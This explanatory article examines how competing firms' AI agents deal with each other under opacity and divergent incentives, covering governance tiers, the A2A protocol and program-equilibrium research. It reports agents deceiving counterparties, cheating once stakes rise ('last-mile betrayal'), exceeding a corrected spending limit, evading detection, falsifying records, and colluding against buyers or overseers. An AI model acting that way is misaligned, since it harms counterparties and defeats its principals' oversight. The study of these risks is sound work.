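# Opacity and divergent incentives between competing organisations' AI agents in a marketplace

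## Agents of different firms in one market

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps on someone's behalf and chooses its own actions. Consumers may use agents to shop, and companies may use them to buy stock, set prices or negotiate with suppliers. Most agents still deal with people or ordinary websites, but as more firms deploy them, agents from different firms begin to deal with each other in markets where those firms want different things.

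When agents of different firms deal with each other in a market, neither firm can see the design, instructions, private data or running state of the other's agent, a condition called opacity. The firms also have divergent incentives, in that some outcomes that are better for one are worse for the other, even if both gain from trading. Together, these two conditions determine how far either firm can rely on what the other's agent offers, states or promises.

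### What an agent consists of, and who stands behind it

Current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that turns the model into an agent. A harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step and the harness turns the plan into an action and returns the result to the model. A scaffold adds tools, such as a browser or a payment service, and often a memory. Instructions set the model's goal and limits. Many copies of the same specification can run at once, each with its own context and each behaving as a separate agent.

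Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, has all of these parts. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes a model, Muse Spark, running on a virtual machine (a self-contained computer in the cloud) with its own browser. Muse remembers details that its user mentioned only once. It can use stored passwords without exposing them to the model, and it pays with a one-time card number. A separate agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve everything that Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks its user before it buys anything. A shop that deals with Muse sees only the messages and the payment.

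Up to four parties influence how an agent behaves in a market. The model developer trains the model, and the deploying firm configures and runs the agent. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the marketplace operator runs the shared environment and sets the terms of participation. These roles often overlap. Meta is both developer and deploying firm for Muse, and the user is the principal. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish companies that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from companies that build agents on other companies' models, such as Sierra and Decagon. Two agents on opposite sides of a deal may therefore run on the same model. Reid and colleagues think counterparties will probably use the same few providers, and point out that a firm cannot observe this unless the shared rules require the other side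 to disclose it.

Birch (2026) observes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that agents have no money, rights or liabilities, so a legal entity behind each one pays from its account. A merchant that receives an order from an agent has to establish which agent it is, whom it acts for, and whether that person or company really told it to buy. The firm that deploys the agent may also have a stake in the sale. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent Muse helps them complete a sale, while keeping it free for most consumers.

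### Three tiers of governance, and the place of marketplaces

How much a firm can do about another firm's agent depends on the rules that bind both firms. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, based its August 2026 framework for the Australian government on this point. The framework, by Reid and colleagues, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

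Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. A company whose help-desk agents pass tickets to one another can inspect, change or switch off any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept a common set of rules, but each still governs only its own agents. The contractual rules cover obligations, liability and disputes, and the technical rules cover message formats, identity systems and monitoring. In open environments, nobody sets rules for everyone or vouches for the counterparties an agent meets, and the framework advises firms to treat every counterparty as a possible adversary.

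Reid and colleagues further divide the broad federated tier by who sets the rules and whether the participants' interests align or diverge.

| | Interests run together | Interests diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants agree the rules among themselves | Banks that share fraud patterns while keeping customer data private | A buyer's procurement agent and a supplier's agent under a standing agreement |
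| One mediating party sets the rules | An insurer's claims agent and the insurer's customers | Marketplaces |

In this framework, agents in a marketplace pursue their own firms' advantage under terms that a single operator sets. The operator can decide who enters and what passes between the agents, but this does not give it control over how each firm builds or instructs its own agent. The framework therefore lists divergent incentives and opaque counterparties as the typical risks of the federated tier.

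An agent can easily cross from the federated tier to the open one. A shopping agent that has agreed to a retailer's terms of use is under federated governance. If the same agent visits another retailer's website unannounced, it is in an open environment, because that retailer has no agreement with it and may not realise that the visitor is software. An operator may also be a party to the trade, as Walmart is when it sells goods and sets the terms on which agents may buy them. The framework treats any agent that a platform brings in as one more participant, which keeps the analysis simple but leaves out the advantage a platform gains from writing the rules.

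### What consumers and firms have deployed

Consumer agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. By 21 October, six weeks after launch, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's Muse, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and Osmonbekov adds that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. OpenAI's rival product, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, who had previously needed a $100 plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a use in which the incentives of the agent's user and the shop diverge, because the shop loses whatever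 the user recovers. The agent notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Companies have used agents more narrowly. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that conclude binding contracts with more suppliers than a human team could handle. Reid and colleagues describe freight agents from HappyRobot that negotiate rates with carriers by phone and email for operators including DHL and Ryder, and pricing systems from vendors such as Revionics that change a retailer's prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Their industry interviews found that, as of mid-2026, firms mostly kept outward-facing agents to tightly limited tasks and could not yet say where a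 flexible, highly autonomous agent would make sense in that role. Consumers don't have this hesitation, because they can let Muse shop for them without a risk department's approval.

### How often both sides are agents

Agents of different firms still rarely negotiate with each other. Reid and colleagues note that the suppliers negotiating with Walmart's agents, which the vendor Pactum provides, are human. Most of the carriers that deal with HappyRobot's agents are human too. Muse and Dots mostly deal with websites that companies designed for people. The website of the Personal Agent Protocol, a proposed standard for such dealings, describes a present all-or-nothing choice in which a company either blocks the agent or has it sign in as its user, able to do anything the user could. Companies put effort into detecting agents, which in turn try to escape detection.

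Agents already interact routinely in markets where they exchange only numbers. Software bids against software in advertising auctions that close within milliseconds, and rival sellers' pricing systems respond to one another's prices, although these sellers don't exchange offers. Much of this software is narrower than a language-model agent and doesn't hold open-ended conversations in which it could persuade or mislead.

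Meta is developing the Personal Agent Protocol with partners including Shopify and Walmart, so that a consumer's agent can deal directly with a company's. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to stop navigating websites as people do. According to Osmonbekov, she also thinks adoption will probably be uneven, because some businesses do not want to give up their customer relationships. Walmart announced its own gateway for shopping agents on 21 October. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) describes a trial version for companies and developers, with controls over what an agent may buy and see.

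Most of what is known about how agents bargain with each other comes from experiments. The largest covered here is a competition run by MIT researchers, which according to PYMNTS involved more than 180,000 negotiations between agents from over 40 countries. *Anthropic’s AI Agents Are Now Making Deals With Each Other* (Malik, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further and let agents trade real goods for real money on behalf of human buyers and sellers. However, Anthropic set up that market itself, so the test is weak evidence about firms that cannot inspect each other's systems.

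*When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a prototype from the MACH Alliance, a business-software industry group, that comes closer to commercial buying. A fictional retailer needs 100 tents, and its agent may pay up to $94 each but must keep that limit secret. Four suppliers' agents offer the tents. RidgeLine fails a credential check and never receives a message. Alpine will not go below $95, so no deal with it is possible. Summit could go as low as $86, and Cascade as low as $89. In the standard run, the buyer's agent waited for all the final offers and chose Cascade's $91.68 over Summit's $92.24. Summit's agent could have dropped its price by about another $6, but the buyer's agent had no way to find that out. In an earlier version without a competitive rival supplier, the buyer's agent paid $91.88 on average and the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs. One working group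 wrote all five agents, so these prices reflect its design choices more than any real market. The setup is still realistic in that each side has a private limit and sees only the other's offers.

### One order, two firms

Suppose an order is worth 100 to a buyer and would cost a supplier 70 to fill. Each company deploys its own agent, so each is both principal and deploying firm, and the agents meet in a marketplace that a third company operates. The buyer's reservation value, the most it would pay, is 100. The supplier's, the least it would accept, is 70. Any price between the two leaves both companies better off than no deal.

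If they agree on a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the supplier gains *p* − 70. The two gains add up to 30, the gains from trade. At a price of 80 the buyer gains 20 and the supplier 10; at 95 the buyer gains 5 and the supplier 25. Both firms have an interest in reaching some agreement, since without one they get nothing, but within the range from 70 to 100, every unit that one firm gains on price is a unit the other loses.

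After the agents agree on a price, either firm can still cheat. The supplier can quietly substitute something cheaper than it promised, and the buyer can withhold part of the payment over an invented complaint. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of this temptation called the prisoner's dilemma. Each side either cooperates, which here means dealing honestly, or defects, which means cheating. The table gives the buyer's payoff first and the supplier's second. These payoffs measure how good each outcome is for a firm, on a different scale from the prices above.

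| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the supplier defects, the buyer gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection pays more in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the supplier. So if each firm chooses what is best for itself, both get 1, although both could have had 3. The total depends on what the firms choose, whereas in the haggling over price it was fixed. It is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do.

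The firms may choose whether to cooperate or defect well before their agents exchange a message, when they write the agents' instructions. In a single deal, with no later business between the firms and no outside penalty for cheating, defecting gives a firm a better result whether its partner is honest or dishonest. This is true even if each firm knows what the other will do. A firm could change the outcome by making its own choice depend on the other's, cooperating only with an agent that will cooperate in return. To do that, it would need some way to tell, before it commits, how the other agent will act.

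## What a firm cannot see of another firm's agent

A buyer could most directly learn how a supplier's agent will act by reading its instructions and watching it work, but opacity prevents this. Opacity depends on which firm is looking, so the same agent can be open to the supplier that runs it and opaque to the buyer that deals with it. It is also a matter of degree, since a firm may see some parts of an agent and not others. A supplier doesn't make its agent less opaque by merely telling the buyer something about it, such as which model it uses, because the buyer cannot check the claim.

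Reid and colleagues use the term "cross-organisational opacity" to mean that a firm cannot inspect the other agent's design, configuration or running state, and also that the two firms' supervision systems do not connect. Each firm keeps its own logs, identity records and monitoring, and nobody can join them unless the firms or the marketplace operator build a way to do so. Separate records matter most after something has gone wrong. If a buyer's agent orders 100 tents and 80 arrive, the buyer can trace the order until it left its own systems, and only the supplier can trace it from there.

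Outside any marketplace, a firm may be unable to find out in advance whose agent it is dealing with, what that agent can do or what it intends. Reid and colleagues list this separately, as counterparty opacity. The firm may not even know that it is dealing with an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI.

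### Layer by layer

The table lists the parts of an agent that a counterparty might want to see, who can normally see each one, and the main reasons for withholding it.

| Layer | Who can normally see it | Main reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Developer and deploying firm | Security, commercial secrecy |
| Model weights | Developer; anyone, if the model is open-weight | Trade secrets |
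| Instructions | Deploying firm; partly the principal | Bargaining position, trade secrets |
| Tools and permissions | Deploying firm; partly the principal | Security |
| Memory | Deploying firm; partly the principal | Privacy, confidentiality owed to others |
| Reasoning | Developer; partly the deploying firm | Bargaining position, trade secrets |
| Logs | Each firm sees its own | Privacy, unconnected systems |
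| Reservation value | Principal and its own agent | Bargaining position |

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what it writes. Developers such as OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, and a firm that rents one of these models only sends text in and gets text back. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, so anyone can download and study them. It is easier to find out which model an agent uses. Staufer and colleagues established from public documents and correspondence with developers that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

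They also found no public information for 227 of the index's 1,350 fields (45 for each agent). The gaps are most common in the fields on safety and on how an agent interacts with other systems, which a counterparty would have most reason to read. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. A buyer cannot learn how a particular supplier has configured an agent even from a complete entry, because entries describe the product as its developer offers it.

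Much of that configuration sits in the agent's instructions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany every message to a model, are generally hidden. Firms have good reason to hide them in a negotiation. If the supplier's prompt lets its agent give a 10% discount when a buyer threatens to leave, a buyer that has read the prompt will threaten to leave every time. Reid and colleagues call this policy exploitation, where an agent identifies a flaw in its counterparty and builds a strategy around it.

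A list of an agent's tools and permissions would also help an attacker, by showing which systems the agent can reach and what it could be tricked into doing. However, a supplier has a legitimate need to know that the buyer's agent is authorised to place an order. The buyer can disclose its agent's authority for that one order and withhold the rest of the list.

A firm may be unable to disclose its agent's memory even if it wants to, because the memory can hold other customers' orders and rival suppliers' quotes. Reid and colleagues point out that such data carries obligations, such as customer consent or contractual confidentiality, and that a firm cannot take it back once another organisation has it. A supplier that opened its agent's memory to one buyer could breach its contracts with all its other buyers.

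Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and in a negotiation this text could include the agent's limit and its plan for approaching it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that even inside one system, a supervising agent usually cannot see the reasoning of the agents it delegates work to, cannot tell what their weights compute, and lacks the text they have read during their own tasks. An agent's explanation of a decision is typically reconstructed after the fact. A buyer has even less access to a supplier's agent, because that agent doesn't work for the buyer and the supplier gains from keeping the agent's reasoning private.

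Firms have the clearest motive to hide the reservation value. In the example order, a supplier that learned that the buyer's limit was 100 could hold out for 99. The principal usually has to give its agent this number, and if another company runs the agent, that company may be able to read it too.

### What agents disclose under the A2A protocol

A technical standard could require agents to reveal some of these layers, but the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a widely supported standard for messages between agents, doesn't. Google published A2A in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports that more than 150 organisations support it and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together using declared abilities and exchanged information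 and need not share their thoughts, plans or tools. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as a benefit because it helps protect private data and intellectual property.

An agent introduces itself with an Agent Card, a file its operator usually publishes at a fixed web address. The card must give a name, a description, a version number, the agent's skills, the technical features it supports and the ways to reach it. It may also name the company behind the agent and carry a digital signature. The format has no field for the model, the instructions, the memory or the limits of the agent's authority. The operator fills in the card itself, and Ghumare compares the examples in the skills entry to product copy. A supplier could rewrite its agent's prompt without changing the version number.

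After a buyer's agent sends a request, it can follow the task through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", but it cannot see what the supplier's agent does while the state is "working". The supplier's agent also decides which messages stay in the task's history, so a buyer that wants a full record has to keep its own copy.

The A2A specification allows extensions that carry extra data, and an agent can show a fuller card to a client that has identified itself. The opacity therefore doesn't come from A2A, which lets firms deal with each other in spite of it. The protocol leaves disclosure to the firms, and they have reasons to avoid it.

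### Conditions that resemble opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of onlookers, and opacity that arises from the algorithms themselves. Opacity between firms is mostly deliberate secrecy. When engineers call neural networks opaque, they usually mean the third form, which also affects a system's owner. Hadfield and Koh write that how and why neural networks work is still largely mysterious, and that we cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimising.

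Each problem can occur without the other. A supplier might run a ten-line pricing rule that any programmer could understand, but it would be opaque to a buyer that had never seen it. If a supplier used a language-model agent and disclosed everything about it, including its weights, the buyer would no longer face opacity but would struggle to predict the agent's behaviour, as the supplier does. Disclosure can remedy secrecy, but only better methods for understanding neural networks can make such an agent easier to predict.

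People haggling over a price hid their limits from each other long before software agents existed. A reservation value is a layer of opacity when a firm stores it in its agent, but the agent's other layers would stay hidden even if both firms announced their values. Suppose the supplier proves that the order costs it 70. The buyer now knows that any price above 70 leaves the supplier better off, but not whether the supplier's agent will hold out for 95, or agree to 80 and then ship a cheaper substitute. In the terms that Rauba and colleagues take from economics, the supplier's cost was hidden information, and an unobserved substitution would be a hidden action.

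An agent can also misdescribe itself without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with a spending limit of $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, its principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. If the seller had asked about the limit, the agent would probably have given a false answer. Two firms' systems may also define "deadline" or "authorised" differently, and language models sometimes fabricate answers. Such errors would occur even if the other firm could see everything, but opacity prevents it from catching them and makes them hard to tell from lies.

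### Shared models, published prompts and displayed weights

Three model families are behind nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, so a buyer and a supplier will often rent the same model, usually without either firm knowing. If the buyer does find out, it can test its own agent to get an idea of how the model responds to threats, flattery or long delays, and the two agents probably share some weaknesses. But the buyer doesn't learn the supplier's instructions, tools, memory or limit. The same model will make different offers if it is told to sell at 71 or more than if it is told to sell at 90 or more, and the buyer can't work out from the model which instruction the supplier gave.

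Even the model may differ, because firms can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. Afterwards, the model also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which it had not done before. Extra training on a narrow subject can therefore change behaviour far outside that subject, and a buyer that tested only the original model would miss the change. A developer that hosts the model for both agents may see more than either trader, because its servers process both firms' instructions, whatever its contracts allow it to do with them.

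A supplier might instead publish its agent's prompt. The buyer can then see how the supplier says it has instructed the agent, and can use a false prompt as evidence in a dispute. But the price limit may sit in a separate database, the developer may add filters or hidden instructions, and the supplier can change the prompt after publishing it. Even with an accurate and complete prompt, the buyer has to guess how the model will apply it. An agent told to deal fairly may still misrepresent its position to close a sale. Reid and colleagues call the difference between what a principal meant and how the agent interprets it the specification-execution gap.

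A supplier could also show the buyer a full set of weights without being able to prove that its agent runs on them. The buyer could study the weights and learn about a model the supplier has, but the agent actually running would remain opaque. Proof of which model ran would close this gap, though the buyer would still not see the agent's instructions.

### What a firm can infer from behaviour

A firm that cannot look inside another firm's agent still sees its offers, replies, delays and deliveries, and can draw definite conclusions from some of them. If a supplier's agent accepts 80, the lowest price it could accept was at most 80, provided that it followed its instructions. If it refuses 75, the buyer learns much less, because the agent's limit may be 78 or it may be holding out for more. Similarly, when Summit's agent stopped at $92.24 in the MACH Alliance's prototype, the buyer's agent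 could not tell whether that was its limit.

Repeated dealings give a firm statistical evidence about the honesty of another firm's agent. Suppose a supplier's agent cheats on 5% of orders at random. The chance that it completes 50 orders without cheating is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, so a buyer that has seen 50 honest orders has some reason to think the true rate is lower than 5%.

This calculation assumes that the next order resembles the last 50. It may not, because an agent can behave well until the stakes are highest and then cheat, a pattern that Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. If the first 50 orders were worth $100 each and the next is worth $50,000, the clean record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the $50,000 order. The supplier may also have replaced its agent after the fiftieth order, in which case the buyer's evidence is about software the supplier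 no longer uses.

Reid and colleagues point out that a test can show that an agent has a capability but cannot rule one out if the other side has an incentive to hide it. If the buyer catches the supplier's agent in a lie, it knows that the agent can lie, but even a hundred truthful answers don't establish that it never will. For firms in a shared marketplace, Reid and colleagues propose monitoring the whole population of agents rather than demanding full inspection of each other's, because such monitoring can detect harmful patterns that no single firm can see.

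### The comparison with human negotiators

Human negotiators are opaque too. A purchasing manager doesn't show suppliers her instructions, memory or reasoning, yet firms trade through such people every day. This is a good argument that opacity alone doesn't make trade impossible, and Reid and colleagues accept part of it. They think firms can extend to agents the practices organisations have long used to coordinate imperfect people, such as limiting what each may do, separating duties, keeping audit trails and checking suppliers.

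A supplier starts out knowing a good deal about any purchasing manager. It knows roughly what tempts, tires or embarrasses her, because its own negotiators are human too. She has a career, so a reputation for cheating may follow her to her next job, and she can go to prison for fraud. She also changes slowly, so she will be much the same person when she signs a contract as when she negotiated it.

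A supplier has less evidence for predicting how an agent will behave than how a human manager will. Within days, a firm can replace the agent's model, rewrite its prompt and clear its memory, all while keeping its name. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal can in theory choose an agent's preferences much more freely than those of a human delegate, and that agents might erase or falsify their records where no robust system keeps them. Dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, as Reid and colleagues note, and it may interpret a task in ways that no employee would. The same flaw can also recur in every copy of an agent, whereas careless managers usually make different mistakes.

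Human psychology is only a partial guide to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose much like the rational agents in economics textbooks or show the same biases as people. But they consider this evidence too limited to justify treating AI agents like people, and cite other work that casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences.

The difference is much smaller for the firm behind the agent. An established supplier has a reputation, assets and managers whom a court can punish, and a buyer can rely on these much as before, whether the supplier negotiates through a person or software. If the seller registered only last week, a human negotiator at least risks her own reputation, while an agent has nothing of its own to lose. Hadfield and Koh add that agents still lack the legal identity and registration that people and firms have, so a buyer may be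 unable to trace an agent to anyone it could sue.

Agents could be easier to know than people in one respect. An agent is software, so a firm that had all of its parts could copy it and see how the copy reacts to an offer of 80, which nobody can do with a purchasing manager.

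## Running a copy of the counterparty: what it would allow and why it is rarely possible

Instantiating an agent means running a working copy of it, with its model, instructions, tools and memory. A buyer that could instantiate a supplier's agent could learn how it would respond to an offer before making one. But in the prisoner's dilemma between the two firms, a forecast alone doesn't help them cooperate, because each firm does better by cheating whatever the other does.

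A forecast does help if the supplier's agent deals honestly only with agents that will deal honestly in return. The buyer then gets a payoff of 3 by sending an honest agent and 1 by sending one that cheats. Since the 1980s, game theorists have worked out how to write such agents, assuming each can read or run the other.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player chooses a program instead of an action. A shared computer runs all the programs, and each program can read the text of the others before it cooperates or defects. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

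Tennenholtz's example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If the buyer and the supplier both submit it, both programs cooperate and each firm gets 3. If the buyer submits a different program, the supplier's program defects and the buyer gets at most 1. The supplier faces the same choice, so neither firm gains by switching, and cooperation is stable even in a single deal. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

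Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so very unequal deals are possible. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026), Carnegie Mellon University researcher Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player can't do better by switching programs, because the second player's program would then defect and leave the first with at most 1. Reading each other's programs can thus protect two firms from being cheated more than they agreed to, but they still have to compete for the larger share.

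Cooperation that depends on identical program text is fragile. Two firms that write their programs separately will hardly ever produce the same text, and one extra space is enough to make both programs defect.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoid this fragility with a program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so nobody can cheat it.

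When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate all the same. The theorem concerns any statement for which a proof system can establish "if this statement is provable, then it is true". For every such statement, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate", and the argument runs as follows:

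1. If the statement is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. The statement is then true.
2. Step 1 follows from the text of the two programs, so the proof system can establish it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

A practical FairBot has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, but the argument still works if that limit is large enough. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. In a market, an agent built like PrudentBot would deal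 honestly with suppliers that can retaliate and cheat those that never do.

Proofs work for short programs with clear logic. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the other program's output if that program is a large neural network. Nearly all the agents that firms now deploy run on such networks, which rules out FairBot for them.

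### Running the other program

A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does, but if both do this, each runs the other without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without examining its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent to see how it would play against this program, and copies that move.

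Suppose the buyer and the supplier both use this program with ε = 0.1. The buyer's program has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise, it runs the supplier's program, which likewise either cooperates immediately or runs the buyer's program. Each call has a 10% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 1/0.1 = 10 calls on average (the original and nine simulations). The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both firms always cooperate and get 3 each.

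If the supplier instead submits a program that always defects, the buyer's program cooperates without checking 10% of the time, which gives the supplier 5. The other 90% of the time, it runs the supplier's program and defects in response, which gives the supplier 1. The supplier's average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than half of what it would have earned by being honest.

An opponent that defects only sometimes is harder to deter. Suppose it defects with probability *q* each time it runs. The ε program defects only if it runs the opponent and sees a defection, so it cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)*q*. The opponent's average payoff is then 3 − (1 − 3ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*², which is below 3 for every positive *q* if ε is at most 1/3. If ε is larger, defecting with a small enough probability pays, even at values of ε where always defecting doesn't.

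| ε | Average number of calls | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from defecting 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 2.92 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.20 | 2.98 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 3.01 |

The limit on ε depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022), the payoff for cheating an honest partner is 4 instead of 5, so ε can be as high as 2/3. Oesterheld also proves that FairBot and the ε program cooperate with each other, as does PrudentBot if it allows for the ε program's occasional blind cooperation. Firms that write their agents separately could therefore cooperate without agreeing on a method. The program that requires the other program's text to be identical to its own cooperates with none of these.

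### Experiments with open code

In game theory, an open-source game is one in which the programs playing can read each other's code. Until recently, people wrote all the programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (December 2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could read and write these programs.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. Newer models would probably score higher, but the task was much easier than reading a commercial agent's code, because the code was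 written for a simple game and contained the whole strategy.

In a second experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents submitted a program that could read the other program, and the two programs played a ten-round game. Before writing its next program, each agent could study the one its opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game on a grid.

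Agents of all three types generally scored best against those told not to deceive, but the advantage was moderate, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Some of the deceptive agents' programs contained code designed mainly to mislead readers, so a firm that publishes its code can also use it to deceive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable. In the coin game, agents that pursued only their own score took over.

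These results are weak evidence that open code itself produces cooperation. The games lasted ten rounds, and repetition can encourage cooperation even between programs that cannot read each other's code. After the first stage, the agents' programs also relied much less on reading the opponent's code during play and more on the record of earlier moves.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read an opponent's program, write a reply to it, and improve the reply using its scores and automated tests. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging game, where the players mostly want the same thing, unlike a buyer and a supplier.

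### How much transparency cooperation needs

Firms in a marketplace usually know something about each other's agents but not everything. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues studied this kind of partial knowledge in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). They worked out what each of eight short programs does against each of the others, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, and verified the results with the proof-checking software Lean. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common.

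With full transparency, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. The limited FairBot was essential, as the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved question about proof length. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

For partial transparency, each program received only probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. At a transparency level of 0 this information is useless, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Each program also had a caution level, the probability of facing a suitable partner that it required before cooperating. With a caution level of 0.8 and information based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated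 population reached it. The threshold was only 0.14 for programs with a caution level of 0.5, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The single sharp threshold depends on the assumption about the unsolved question, but high transparency led to full cooperation under either answer.

If commercial agents behave similarly, learning one more fact about a supplier's agent, such as which model it runs on, may have no effect until the buyer knows enough to cross the threshold. This is a large extrapolation from eight tiny programs. Duclaux and colleagues expect large language models to show the same general pattern but did not test any as players.

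Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a danger. They are concerned with AI systems that developers use to check on one another, where cooperation between the systems would be collusion against the people relying on them. Rival suppliers could likewise use transparency to collude against a buyer. Suppose two suppliers can each fill the buyer's order at a cost of 70, and both quote 95. Each wins the order half the time and earns 12.5 on average. A supplier that quoted 94 instead would win every time and earn 24, and this incentive to undercut normally pushes prices down. But if the suppliers' agents can read each other's code, each can quote 95 if it sees that the other will do the same, and 71 otherwise. A supplier that quotes 94 then loses the order, so both quote 95 and the buyer pays it. Pricing software can also keep prices high without access to a rival's code, but open code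 gives suppliers a direct way to do it. A marketplace that opened every agent to every other would therefore make it easier for suppliers to fix prices, even as it helped buyers and suppliers trust each other.

### Which premises fail in a marketplace

These methods work between a buyer and a supplier only if each firm has the other agent's full configuration and proof that the agent it will deal with uses that configuration. Each agent must also behave the same way in a copy as it would in the deal, the firms must be able to afford to run the copies, and both must agree to the copying.

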